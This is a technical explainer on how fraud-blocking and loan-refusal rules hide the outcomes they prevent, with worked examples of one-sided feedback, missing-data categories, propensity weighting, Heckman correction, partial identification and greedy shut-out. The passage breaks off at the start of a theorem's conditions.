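# Policy-induced censorship in sequential decisions

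## How blocking a transaction hides its outcome

Policy-induced censorship occurs when a decision rule prevents an outcome from happening or from being observed. A bank that refuses a loan does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. A card issuer that blocks a payment as suspected fraud does not find out whether the payment was honest. The organisation has a record of the case and its decision, but not the outcome that would show whether the decision was right. It usually builds its next rule from these records, so the missing outcomes affect that rule too.

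Card payments are a clear example of policy-induced censorship because the decisions are quick, numerous and nearly automatic. Lending is another example, with better public data, since banks and card networks almost never release transaction records with real fraud outcomes.

### Three actions and their costs

When someone pays by card, the merchant sends a request over a card network to the bank that issued the card, and an answer must come back while the customer waits. The request includes the amount, the merchant, the country and the card's recent history. A model uses these features to estimate the probability of fraud, and a rule chooses an action based on that probability. In *The Fundamental Limits of Fraud Detection in Card Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026), written at Mastercard, the rule can approve, challenge or decline the payment. Challenging a payment means first demanding extra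 proof of identity, such as a code sent to the customer's phone.

Commercial software offers much the same choices. Stripe, which processes payments for online merchants, lets a merchant write rules, such as blocking every payment over 1,000 dollars. Its software also recommends whether to block each payment, let it continue, or request 3D Secure, a procedure in which the card issuer checks who is paying.

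Dhama attaches a loss to an approved fraud, to a declined honest payment and to every challenge, and no loss to the remaining cases. The amounts stay open in that model. Suppose they are 100, 10 and 2, in any currency:

| Action | Cost if the payment is fraudulent | Cost if the payment is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 100 | 0 |
| Challenge | 2 | 2 |
| Decline | 0 | 10 |

The 100 is the money lost to the thief. The 10 covers the lost fee and the annoyance of a customer whose card did not work, and the 2 is the inconvenience of the extra step. Using 2 for every challenge is a simplification, because a thief who has the victim's phone may pass the challenge and an honest customer may give up halfway.

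Now let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, and leave the challenge aside for a moment. Approving costs 100p on average. Declining costs 10(1 − p), because it only hurts when the payment was honest. The two are equal when

100p = 10(1 − p), so 110p = 10, so p = 1/11, or about 9.1%.

This is the cut-off fraud probability, above which declining costs less than approving. For other amounts, the cut-off is the cost of a wrong decline divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a missed fraud.

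The cut-off is far below one half. Elkan (2001) made the general point with this example in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, noting that it can be rational to refuse a large card transaction that is most likely legitimate. For example, suppose a payment has a 10% probability of fraud, and approving it costs 10 on average while declining it costs 9. The rule should decline it, even though nine out of ten such declines hit an honest customer and nobody sees which ones.

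In practice, the costs depend on the size of the payment. In Elkan's example, a bank that approves a payment gains 2% of the amount if it is honest and loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent. Refusing a payment costs the bank 20 dollars if the customer was honest and gains it 20 dollars if the refusal stopped a criminal. These figures put the cut-off at about 15% for a 100-dollar payment and just under 4% for a 1,000-dollar one. Fixed costs of 100, 10 and 2 leave out this variation but make the arithmetic much easier to follow.

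A challenge with a flat cost of 2 beats approval when 100p exceeds 2, so when p is above 2%, and beats declining when 10(1 − p) exceeds 2, so when p is below 80%. If challenges are cheap and dependable, a rule would therefore approve below 2%, decline above 80% and challenge everything in between, and the 1/11 threshold would never apply. That threshold matters when no challenge is possible, such as when a merchant collects a subscription payment while the customer is asleep.

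Most payments are far from any of these lines. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank (EBA, 2025) reported that payment fraud in the European Economic Area was about 0.002% of the value of transactions in 2024, which still amounted to 4.2 billion euros. The hard decisions concern the few payments that look unusual, and it is among these that the rule starts to hide outcomes.

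### The outcome and whether anyone sees it

Statisticians use potential outcomes to reason about what would have happened. A potential outcome is the result that would follow from a given action, whether or not anyone takes it. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) write Y(d) for the result under decision d. Each case has one potential outcome for every possible decision, but we observe only the one for the decision actually made.

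For a card payment, the relevant potential outcome is Y(approve), which is 1 if the payment would prove fraudulent once approved and 0 if it would prove legitimate. A stolen-card payment that the bank blocks still has Y(approve) = 1, even though no money moved. "Outcome" on its own means this quantity. For a loan, it is whether the applicant would default if the bank granted it.

Alongside the outcome goes an observation indicator, O, which equals 1 when the outcome comes to light and 0 when it does not. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, lay out the order of events for a lender:

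1. The lender puts a model into use.
2. An applicant arrives, and the lender sees the applicant's features.
3. The model computes a score, and the lender accepts the applicant if the score reaches a threshold.
4. If the lender accepted, O = 1 and the lender later sees whether the applicant repaid. Otherwise O = 0.

For payments with no challenge option, O = 1 exactly when the estimated fraud probability is below 1/11. The same comparison determines both whether the payment is approved and whether its outcome can be observed. Dhama's version of O also requires that the label arrive in time and that the issuing bank report it, because real fraud labels can be late, wrong or missing even for approved payments.

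Lending data show how many outcomes can go unobserved this way. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub issued 53,367 of those loans, and 8,644 of them defaulted. It rejected the other 337,277 applications, about 86% of the total, so they have no repayment outcomes. A German bank in *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of those accepted defaulted. The default rates in these data, about 16% and 4%, describe only the applicants the lenders accepted. The repayment records alone cannot give the rates for all applicants.

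The same gap affects anyone testing a replacement for the current rule. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the decision system that one hopes to improve. If the new rule would approve a payment that the old rule declined, the old records contain no outcome for scoring that decision.

A challenged payment falls between an approved one and a declined one in how much it reveals about the outcome. If the customer passes, the payment goes through and may later turn out well or badly, but this is the result of a payment with proof of identity, Y(challenge), which can differ from Y(approve). If the customer fails, the payment stops, and the person may have been a thief or a customer who had left their phone at home. A challenge that separated thieves from customers perfectly would reveal the outcome as fully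 as an approval does, while one that separated them badly would reveal almost nothing. Dhama's model counts only declines as hiding the outcome, which is generous because it treats every challenge as revealing it.

### What each action reveals

In learning theory, the learner is the procedure that makes decisions and revises its rule as results come in. Theorists classify decision problems by the feedback the learner gets after acting. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the two standard cases. Under full feedback, the learner gets the loss that every action would have produced, like an investor who puts all their money into one stock each day and can read the closing prices of all the others. Under bandit feedback, the learner gets only the loss from the action it took. For example, a website that shows a visitor one advertisement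 can record whether the visitor clicked on it, but gets no information about the advertisements it didn't show.

Payment decisions fit neither case. They have one-sided feedback: the outcome is visible after one action, approve, and invisible after another, decline. With the costs above, and with a challenge that gives away nothing about the payer, the three kinds of feedback compare like this:

| Action taken | Full feedback | Bandit feedback | One-sided feedback |
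|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Cost of all three actions | Cost of approving (0 or 100) | The outcome, and so the cost of all three actions |
| Challenge | Cost of all three actions | Cost of challenging (always 2) | Cost of challenging (always 2) |
| Decline | Cost of all three actions | Cost of declining (0 or 10) | Nothing |

In the top right cell, if an approved payment proves fraudulent, the bank knows that approving cost 100, declining would have cost 0 and a challenge would have cost 2. If the payment proves honest, the three costs are 0, 10 and 2. One approval therefore reveals the cost of all three actions. After a decline, the bank has paid either 0 or 10, but it sees only the payment's features and has no record showing which.

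Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, stress this difference from the bandit case. Under bandit feedback, a learner always observes the loss from its own choice. A bank with a known cost table could then infer the outcome of a declined transaction, because a loss of 10 would mean the customer was honest. Under one-sided feedback, the bank still incurs the loss when it declines a transaction but does not observe it. Alon and colleagues describe such a learner as one that is not "self-aware".

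They draw feedback as a graph, with the actions as points and an arrow from one action to another whenever taking the first reveals the cost of the second. In the payment problem, approve has arrows to all three actions, including itself. Challenge has an arrow only to itself, which adds no information because its cost of 2 was already known. Decline has no outgoing arrows.

### Regret

To judge how well a learner copes with all this, theorists add up its costs and compare them with a benchmark. The horizon, T, is the number of decisions over which they count. Regret is the learner's total loss over the horizon minus the total loss of the best fixed rule in a stated class, on the same sequence of payments:

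Regret(T) = Σ c(aₜ, yₜ) − min Σ c(π(xₜ), yₜ)

Here xₜ is the features of payment t, yₜ is its outcome, aₜ is the learner's action, and c is the cost in the table. The minimum is over every rule π in the class, and each sum is over all T payments. If the learner acts partly at random, its expected total cost replaces the first sum.

The comparison class matters a lot. Alon and colleagues compare the learner with always taking the single best action. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) compares it with the best rule in a class of rules that use the features, which is the more natural benchmark for a bank.

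Suppose 1,000 payments arrive, 900 domestic with 9 frauds and 100 foreign with 20 frauds. Approving a fraud costs 100, declining an honest payment costs 10, and challenging any payment costs 2. A learner that approves all domestic payments and declines all foreign ones loses 900 to domestic fraud and 800 by turning away 80 honest foreign customers, for a total of 1,700. Always approving would have cost 2,900, always declining 9,710 and always challenging 2,000, so the learner's regret against the best single action is −300, which looks good. But a rule that can treat domestic and foreign payments differently could have approved the domestic payments and challenged the foreign ones for 900 + 200 = 1,100. Against the best such rule, the learner's regret is 600.

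The learner cannot do this calculation itself, because its records include the 900 in fraud losses but not the 800. Only an outside observer who knows every outcome can calculate regret, so the theory concerns what a learner without that knowledge can guarantee. Alon and colleagues say that a player is learning if its regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, T, so that the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero as T increases.

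The cost table has a zero wherever the action was the right one, so its totals are not profits or losses that a bank could report. Elkan warns against reading such a table as a statement of accounts, citing a well-known set of German loan data in which refusing a good borrower costs 1, accepting a bad one costs 5 and everything else costs 0. If one bank has one customer of each kind (good or bad, accepted or refused) and another has four good borrowers, all accepted, their assets end up 8 apart, but their totals in the table differ by only 6. This does not change the decisions, because a table like this shifts the cost of every action by the same amount for any given customer. Regret is unaffected for the same reason, since it is the difference between two totals over the same payments.

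### The same structure under other names

Several fields met this problem separately and named it for themselves.

Learning theorists call this problem apple tasting, following Helmbold, Littlestone and Long's *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (1992). The learner in that paper gets feedback only on the instances it accepts, much as a person finds out whether an apple is rotten by biting into it. Lakkaraju and colleagues called it the selective labels problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases the defendant. Credit scorers speak of reject inference, which *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) describes as the use of past applications that have features but no known repayment because the lender rejected them. *Generalization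 Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback* (2024) uses the term censored feedback for any decision-maker who sees true labels only for individuals who clear a threshold.

The literatures occasionally cite one another. *How Costly is Noise* (2021), on consumer credit, links rejected applicants in credit scoring to selective labels in bail research and to what economists have long called unobserved potential outcomes.

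## Why this is not ordinary missing data

Statisticians have studied missing data systematically since the 1970s and have standard methods for handling it, but which method works depends on why the values are missing. When a simple automatic rule blocks payments or refuses loans, the unseen outcomes are missing at random, although writers on these subjects often call them "not missing at random". Where that description is correct, it still leaves out much of the problem.

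### The three categories

The usual classification goes back to a 1976 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin. Let X stand for the recorded features of a payment, with Y and O as its outcome and observation indicator, as before. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, a study of credit scoring, separate the categories by what the chance of seeing the outcome depends on:

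- Missing completely at random: P(O = 1 | X, Y) = P(O = 1). The chance is the same for every case, as it would be if a lender granted loans by lottery.
- Missing at random: P(O = 1 | X, Y) = P(O = 1 | X). The chance may depend on the recorded features, but once those are fixed it does not depend on the outcome.
- Missing not at random: P(O = 1 | X, Y) ≠ P(O = 1 | X). Even among cases with identical features, the chance differs between good outcomes and bad ones.

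The name of the middle category misleads people. Missing at random allows declined payments to be far more fraudulent than approved ones overall. It only requires that, among payments with the same recorded features, the approved and the declined contain the same share of fraud:

P(Y = 1 | X, O = 0) = P(Y = 1 | X, O = 1).

An analyst who accepts this equation can measure the fraud rate for each kind of payment among the approved cases and apply it to declined cases of the same kind. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) calls Rubin's version the weakest simple condition under which an analyst can ignore the process that removed the data and still draw correct conclusions. It also notes that nobody can test the condition, because a test would need the hidden outcomes.

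Authors disagree about what "missing at random" covers. According to *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013), Rubin's definition concerns only the pattern of missing values that actually occurred, while most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. Under Rubin's definition, a month in which the bank happened to approve every payment satisfies the condition automatically. The stricter definition is the useful one for judging a rule, because the rule may decline some of next month's payments.

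Economists have been the most sceptical about assuming the condition. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that it is rarely credible for passively observed data and that scientists agree on it only in ideal randomised experiments. A bank with an automatic rule can't check the condition against the outcomes either, but because it wrote the rule, it can look up whether the decision depends on anything besides the recorded features.

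### A fixed threshold is missing at random

The rule that approves a payment when its estimated fraud probability is below 1/11, and declines it otherwise, uses only the recorded features X. A fraudulent payment and an honest one with the same features therefore get the same decision, so P(O = 1 | X, Y) and P(O = 1 | X) are equal, both 1 or both 0. The outcomes are missing at random by definition, without any assumption about thieves or customers.

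Data can be missing at random even when missingness depends on recorded variables. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* follows this definition, classing rejection that depends solely on the scorecard's variables as missing at random and any other rejection as missing not at random (MNAR). People who call the labels of declined payments MNAR usually have a different fact in mind, that declined payments contain more fraud. Dhama (2026), in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, calls payment labels a "structured MNAR problem" because missingness depends on variables relevant to fraud, but the paper's estimator assumes at each stage that the recorded history accounts for that dependence. *The price of a weak shadow variable* likewise treats rejection by a credit scorecard as non-ignorable by construction.

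So the standard repair ought to apply. It is called inverse-propensity weighting. The propensity e(X) is the probability that the rule approves a payment with features X. The method counts each approved payment 1/e(X) times, so that it also stands in for the similar payments that the rule declined. Horvitz and Thompson published the idea in 1952. For n payments the estimated fraud rate is

(1/n) Σ Oᵢ Yᵢ / e(Xᵢ),

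and its average is right because

E[O · Y / e(X)] = E[P(O = 1 | X, Y) · Y / e(X)] = E[e(X) · Y / e(X)] = E[Y].

The middle step replaces P(O = 1 | X, Y) with e(X) under the missing-at-random condition. The last step cancels e(X), which is valid only where e(X) is above zero.

Suppose a bank receives a million payments. Of these, 900,000 are ordinary, with a fraud rate of 0.2%, or 1,800 frauds. Another 80,000 are riskier, with a rate of 3%, or 2,400 frauds. The remaining 20,000 look so risky that the bank's rule always declines them. Suppose the bank approves all the ordinary payments and a quarter of the riskier ones, chosen at random. It finds 600 frauds among the 20,000 riskier payments it approves, so the raw fraud rate among approved payments is 2,400 out of 920,000, or 0.26%. Weighting counts each of those 20,000 payments four times, which recovers all 4,200 frauds in the first two groups,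 a rate of 0.43% across their 980,000 payments.

This method requires a condition called overlap. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) uses the strict form, in which every action has a propensity of at least some fixed η > 0 for every kind of case. When η is tiny, the method still works on average, but the weights become very large. If the bank approved one in 1,000 of the 20,000 worst-looking payments, again by lottery, it would see 20 outcomes, each with a weight of 1,000. One fraud more or fewer among those 20 would move the estimated overall fraud rate by 0.1 percentage points.

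A common measure of this damage is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. With the lottery on the riskier group alone, it is about 787,000. Adding the 20 heavy payments reduces it to about 47,000, even though the bank has more data. The measure is unreliable when weights are extreme. In a simulation with two million cases in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, the theoretical value was 96,000, but three runs gave 88,000, 110,000 and 18,000.

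The fixed rule approves none of the 20,000 payments, so their propensity is zero and their weight is 1/0. Software that sums over approved payments still returns an estimate without raising an error. It reports 4,200 frauds in a million, or 0.42%, which assumes that every declined payment was legitimate. If it divides by the sum of the weights instead, it reports 0.43%, which assumes that declined payments had the same fraud rate as approved ones. Neither assumption is plausible. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) describes weighting as "unidentified rather than merely noisy" when the rule that produced the data is deterministic. A larger sample reduces noise, but it adds no information about payments that the rule never approves.

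Data are missing at random if declined payments with features X have the same fraud rate as approved payments with features X. Under a fixed threshold, no approved payments share the features of a declined payment, so the condition is true but useless for estimating the fraud rate of declined payments.

The remaining option is extrapolation: fitting a curve where outcomes exist and extending it to where they don't. Kozodoi and colleagues note that when data are missing at random, a model such as logistic regression needs no correction for the selection. That holds if the model has the right shape everywhere, including the region without outcomes. Suppose a merchant blocks every payment over 1,000 dollars, and the fraud rate among smaller payments climbs steadily from 1% at 200 dollars to 5% at 1,000. A straight line through those rates predicts 15% at 3,000 dollars, above the 9.1% cut-off,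 so blocking looks right. A curve that follows the same line up to 1,000 dollars and then stays at 5% implies that blocking a 3,000-dollar payment is a mistake. Both fit the approved payments equally well, so data on those payments can't show which is right.

Extrapolation is more reliable close to the threshold. If fraud risk changes smoothly, the merchant can learn a good deal about payments just over 1,000 dollars from those just under it. Manski makes the general point that studies exploiting administrative thresholds can give credible answers for people near the threshold but not for people far from it. Another common remedy is to drop the cases without overlap and report on the rest. *DOLCE* (2025) objects that this changes the population under study and does not help when the unsupported cases are the ones of interest. Those cases matter to anyone checking a fraud rule because they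 include honest customers who were wrongly blocked.

### Decisions that use unrecorded information

Outcomes are missing not at random when the decision depends on something the data do not contain. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) includes a diagram in which a human decision depends on both the recorded features and context unavailable to any model, while an algorithm's prediction depends only on the recorded features. For example, a doctor may consult a test result that has not yet reached the patient's file. Kozodoi and colleagues give an example from British lending, where staff may reject an applicant with a County Court Judgment (a court order over an unpaid debt) even though the scorecard recommended a loan.

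In this case, weighting can fail even when overlap holds. Suppose 10,000 payments share the same recorded features and 500 of them are fraudulent. An analyst phones some of the cardholders and declines 1,000 payments, of which 300 are fraudulent. The analyst approves the other 9,000, of which 200 are fraudulent. The propensity is 0.9, well above zero, so each approved fraud counts 1/0.9 times. The weighted estimate is therefore 222 frauds, a rate of 2.2%, when the true rate is 5%. The estimate is too low because the analyst approved 40% of the fraudulent payments and 93% of the honest ones, and the recorded features don't explain the difference.

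A challenge is useful only because thieves fail it more often than customers do, so by design the payments that go through have a lower fraud rate than the whole group challenged. Suppose a bank challenges 1,000 payments with the same features, 100 of them fraudulent, and 90 thieves and 45 honest customers fail. Of the 865 payments that go through, 10 are fraudulent. Estimating the group's fraud rate from these payments would give about 1.2% instead of 10%, and running more challenges would not correct the error.

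Whether outcomes are missing at random also depends on which records the analyst has. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that a lender can change its scorecard repeatedly and still treat the outcomes as missing at random, if it documented every change and knows the approval policy completely. If a privacy law later forbids the lender to use one of the old features, the same outcomes become missing not at random for an analyst working without that feature. Even a fully automatic lender doesn't completely control which outcomes are missing. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) observe that an approved applicant may turn the loan down for private reasons, which also leaves no repayment record.

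The best-known correction for such cases is the one that the economist James Heckman proposed in 1979. It models the decision and the outcome together:

approve if a(W) + u > 0, and outcome = b(X) + v.

Here W is the set of recorded facts that enter the decision, u the decider's unrecorded reasons, and v the unrecorded causes of the outcome. If u and v are correlated, the approved cases are a skewed sample, since the decider let them through partly for reasons that bear on how they turn out. Heckman assumed that u and v jointly follow a normal distribution. With u scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the average of v among approved cases is then

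ρσ · φ(a(W)) / Φ(a(W)),

where ρ is the correlation, σ the standard deviation of v, and φ and Φ the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal curve. The first step fits the approval model to all cases, which is possible because declined cases have features too, and computes the fraction φ/Φ for each one. The second step regresses the outcomes of the approved cases on X and that fraction together, and so strips out the skew. The fraction is about 0.2 for a case with a 90% chance of approval, 0.8 at 50%, and 1.75 at 10%, so the correction grows as approvals become rarer.

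Heckman's method relies heavily on the normal curve, which describes how unrecorded reasons relate to outcomes that nobody saw, so data can support it only indirectly. In practice, the method also needs a recorded variable that affects approval but has no effect of its own on the outcome, such as how busy the analysts were that day. Without one, φ/Φ is a smooth function of the same features as b(X), and the second step can hardly separate the two. Under a fixed threshold, the recorded features settle every decision, so there is no u and the first step has no variation to fit. Heckman's method therefore addresses overrides but not the missing overlap of an automatic rule.

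Meng and Schmidt adapted the idea to yes-or-no outcomes, such as default, in 1985, using a pair of linked probability models. Kozodoi and colleagues consider that version sound for credit scoring if the outcomes are missing not at random and the errors are normal. But *Towards a Better Microcredit Decision* (2022) reports that one study found a fairly small improvement on a lender's private data, and others found that the method did not work well.

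Another approach is to look for a shadow variable, a recorded fact that predicts the outcome but plays no part in the decision once the outcome and the other features are fixed. *The price of a weak shadow variable* re-examined the German bank's loan data and a second, much larger set, and found no usable shadow variable in either. This was inevitable because the lender scores applicants on whatever predicts default, so it has already used any characteristic good enough to serve as a shadow variable. The same objection applies to fraud models, because their builders also include every signal that helps.

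### Data that a learning rule collects

So far the propensities have been fixed. If a bank updates its rule as results come in, today's propensities depend on earlier outcomes. The outcomes can still be missing at random at every step if each decision uses only recorded information. But the cases are no longer independent draws, and that is enough to bias a plain average.

Suppose a bank tries out a new type of merchant whose payments have a 10% fraud rate. It approves one payment. If that payment is fraudulent it stops, and if it is honest it approves one more. Imagine 1,000 merchant types treated like this:

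- 100 of them produce a fraud at once, and their recorded fraud rate stays at 100%.
- 90 produce an honest payment and then a fraud, for a recorded rate of 50%.
- 810 produce two honest payments, for a recorded rate of 0%.

The average of the recorded rates is 14.5%, though the true rate is 10% for every merchant type. An unlucky start ends the sampling and leaves a high average on file, while a lucky start leads to more sampling, which pulls the average back towards the true rate. Pooling the merchant types removes the bias, since 190 of the 1,900 payments the bank approved were fraudulent, exactly 10%. But the rule acts on the separate estimates for each type, which are biased.

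Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this holds for any procedure that repeatedly chooses which of several options to sample and meets two conditions. First, a better average so far never makes the procedure less inclined to choose an option, other things being equal. Second, when the procedure passes over an option, that option's past results do not affect which of the others it picks. Under these conditions, every option's observed average is, in expectation, at or below its true mean, and equals it only if the number of samples does not depend on the option's own results. The theorem concerns rewards, whereas a fraud rate counts failures, so the bias reverses and the rule tends to overestimate fraud.

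They also give an exact formula for the bias when a procedure samples two options once each, then samples the leader again, with ties going to the first. If the success rates are μ₁ and μ₂, the bias of the first option's average is −½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂. With μ₁ = 0.9 and μ₂ = 1, this is −0.045, the same 4.5-point error as in the merchant example, with honest outcomes counted as successes. In simulations with three options and 500 rounds, all the averages were too low. Under a greedy rule, the bias of the best option levelled off at a nonzero value because the rule can keep choosing a worse option. Under a rule that allows for uncertainty, that bias soon shrank to nothing.

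The size of the error in longer runs became clear only recently. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, study rules that add a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried options. For the textbook version of such a rule, the bias measured in standard errors shrinks like 1/√(log T), where T is the number of decisions, so going from a thousand decisions to a million reduces it by only 29%. They also found that this bias times the square root of the regret approaches a constant, so halving the bias means accepting about four times the regret.

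The bias does the most harm when options tie for best, because chance results keep switching the choice between them. An option that is clearly the best gets so many samples that its bias is negligible. A clearly worse option is also biased, but its small sample is the bigger problem. These results come from a model with bandit feedback rather than one-sided feedback, so the numbers do not transfer directly. For a bank, the nearest equivalent to a tie would be a group of payments whose fraud rate lies close to the cut-off, where approving and declining cost about the same.

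The bias also makes confidence intervals and tests unreliable. *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification* (2025) notes that even ordinary least squares can lose its usual normally distributed error when earlier results influence which cases enter the sample. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) gives a condition, due to Lai and Wei (1982), that restores normality: the number of samples of each option must settle around a fixed sequence that grows without limit. A rule that permanently stops approving some kind of payment violates this condition. Wang and colleagues note that propensity weighting, the natural fix, requires every option to have a positive chance of selection at each moment, which rules without randomness do not provide.

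### What the records can still establish

If no assumption about the declined payments is safe, an analyst can simply ask which fraud rates the records leave open. This approach is called partial identification, and Manski has developed it since 1989. The overall rate splits into a part that the bank sees and a part that it doesn't:

P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | O = 1) · P(O = 1) + P(Y = 1 | O = 0) · P(O = 0).

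Only P(Y = 1 | O = 0) is unknown, and it lies between 0 and 1. In the example of the million payments, if the bank now approves all of the first two groups and declines the 20,000, the approved payments contain 1,800 + 2,400 = 4,200 frauds. The overall fraud rate is then 4,200 / 1,000,000 = 0.42% if every declined payment was honest, and 24,200 / 1,000,000 = 2.42% if every one was fraudulent. The records are consistent with every rate in between. This interval is 2 percentage points wide, which is the share of payments declined.

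Ten million payments of the same kind would contain 42,000 known frauds and 200,000 declined payments, and the interval would again run from 0.42% to 2.42%. More data makes the estimate of each endpoint more precise but doesn't narrow the gap between them, because the same share of the new payments is declined. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proves the corresponding result for numerical outcomes. The interval's width grows in proportion to the share of outcomes missing, and no valid interval can be narrower without further information.

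Such intervals are often considered too wide to use. Manski recounts that the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similarly cautious treatment of survey non-response in 1954, and that Cochran later played it down for that reason. Assuming that every declined payment had a fraud probability above 1/11 would narrow the interval, but it takes for granted that the rule was right about the payments it declined, which is the point in dispute. Under that assumption, at least 1,818 of the 20,000 would be fraudulent and the lower end would rise to 0.60%.

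Manski narrows the interval by combining groups that were treated differently but plausibly share the same underlying rate. He imagines three clinicians whose records bound patients' survival probability between 0.4 and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, and 0.5 and 1. If their patients are alike, the true probability must lie in all three ranges, so between 0.5 and 0.6. A bank could try the same with two systems that receive similar payments. The gain depends on the systems rating different payments as risky. If one system only applies a stricter threshold to the same score, it approves a subset of the payments the other approves, so its interval contains the other's and combining them doesn't narrow the range any further.

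Rambachan and colleagues take a middle course by letting the analyst state how much the bad-outcome rate of unselected cases could differ from that of selected cases with the same features, then deriving the range of conclusions this allows. When they applied the method to personal loans at a large Australian bank, the results depended heavily on that choice. An analysis that ignored unrecorded information suggested that a benchmark credit score was more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. Rambachan and colleagues report how strong the unrecorded influence would have to be for that gap to disappear, so readers can judge whether an influence that strong is plausible. The method needs overlap, though, because it starts from the outcomes of selected cases with the same features. It has no such starting point for the 20,000 payments that the rule always declines.

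Comparing two rules can be easier than measuring either one. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, observe that cases neither rule approves contribute the same unknown amount to both, so the uncertainty about them cancels. Suppose a proposed rule would approve 5,000 of the 20,000 declined payments and otherwise copy the current one. If a missed fraud costs 100 and a wrong decline costs 10, the proposed rule could cost anywhere from 50,000 less to 500,000 more than the current one. Computing a separate interval for each rule and subtracting gives a needlessly wide range, from 200,000 less to 650,000 more. Guerdan and colleagues assume overlap in their general treatment, but this cancellation does not depend on it. The narrower range still includes zero, so it does not show which rule is better.

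Sometimes the records are enough to settle the question. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) tests whether some alternative to an existing algorithm makes fewer errors for each of two groups of people without treating the groups less equally. The test fills in every missing outcome with the existing algorithm's prediction, which is the least favorable assumption for an alternative. If an alternative still does better, it would do better whatever the missing outcomes were. The result needs no assumption about how the cases were selected, but it does require that both good and bad outcomes are observed for every kind of case, so it excludes kinds of payment that the rule never approves. The paper also shows that if outcomes are missing at random and strict overlap holds, the whole trade-off between accuracy and equal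 treatment can be identified exactly.

The records are consistent with any fraud rate from 0% to 100% among the always-declined payments, so they can't show whether the rate is above or below the 9.1% cut-off. To decide anyway, Manski favours choosing the action whose largest possible loss, compared with the best action, is smallest. Declining all 20,000 payments can cost at most 10 per payment more than the best choice, if all were honest, while approving them all can cost 100 per payment more, if all were fraudulent. Approving one in eleven at random lowers the worst case to about 9.1 per payment and would also begin to reveal the group's fraud rate.

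A bank with a fixed threshold can always use its own records to check whether it should have declined more payments, but not whether it should have declined fewer. Suppose someone proposes also declining the 80,000 riskier payments that the bank approved. The bank knows that these payments cost it 240,000 in fraud and that declining them would have cost 776,000 in lost honest business, so it can reject the proposal. It can't test a proposal to approve the 20,000 payments it declined, because it has no record of how they would have turned out.

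## How a rule can confirm its own mistakes

If a bank keeps updating its rule on the outcomes it sees, it corrects wrong approvals over time as they lead to fraud losses, but a wrong decline can last as long as the bank uses the rule.

### One unlucky sample

Suppose a new type of merchant appears, and 5% of its payments are fraudulent. Approving a payment costs 100 × 0.05 = 5 on average and declining one costs 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, so the bank should approve them all. But it doesn't know the fraud rate, so it approves the first 20 payments and then declines all later ones if the observed rate exceeds the 9.1% cut-off. The bank would keep approving after one fraud in the 20 (5%) but stop after two (10%).

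The chance of no fraud in 20 payments is 0.95²⁰, or 35.8%, and the chance of exactly one is 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or 37.7%. That leaves a 26% chance of two or more. If that happens, the bank declines this merchant type for good, because the observed fraud rate no longer changes. Every later payment then costs 9.5 instead of 5, an extra 4.5. Averaged over lucky and unlucky starts, regret grows by about 1.2 per payment, so it reaches about 119,000 after 100,000 payments and the average per payment never shrinks towards zero.

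The 26% chance of a permanent shut-out assumes that a bank with a lucky start never checks the rate again. A greedy rule, which acts on its current best estimate and never approves a case in order to learn, recalculates the rate after every payment. A run of frauds can then push the rate over the cut-off at any later point, and one crossing makes the shut-out permanent. Counting those later crossings raises the chance to 38%.

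The opposite mistake corrects itself. Suppose the true fraud rate is 15%, so the bank should decline. There is a 17.6% chance that the first 20 payments contain at most one fraud and the bank keeps approving. But each new payment adds to the record, and the observed rate climbs towards 15%. On average it passes the cut-off within 35 more payments, each costing 6.5 more than declining would have, so the mistake costs little more than 200.

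A larger first sample helps, but only for groups whose true rate is well away from the cut-off. With 200 approvals, the chance of shutting out the 5% group falls below 1%. The bank would still shut out a group with a true rate of 8% about a quarter of the time, even though that group is also worth approving. The extra cost is then only 1.2 per payment, but it continues indefinitely.

### The greedy failure theorem

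Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, prove that the same thing happens to a learner that fits a regression model instead of counting frauds group by group. Each case has features x and a value

y = μ(x·β*) + ε,

where β* is an unknown list of weights, μ is a known increasing function, and ε is normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The learner should accept a case when its expected value is above a cut-off c, and it sees y only for the cases it accepts. A wrong decision costs the distance between the expected value and c. High values are good here, as with the profit on a loan, so the direction is the reverse of a fraud probability.

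The theorem has three conditions:

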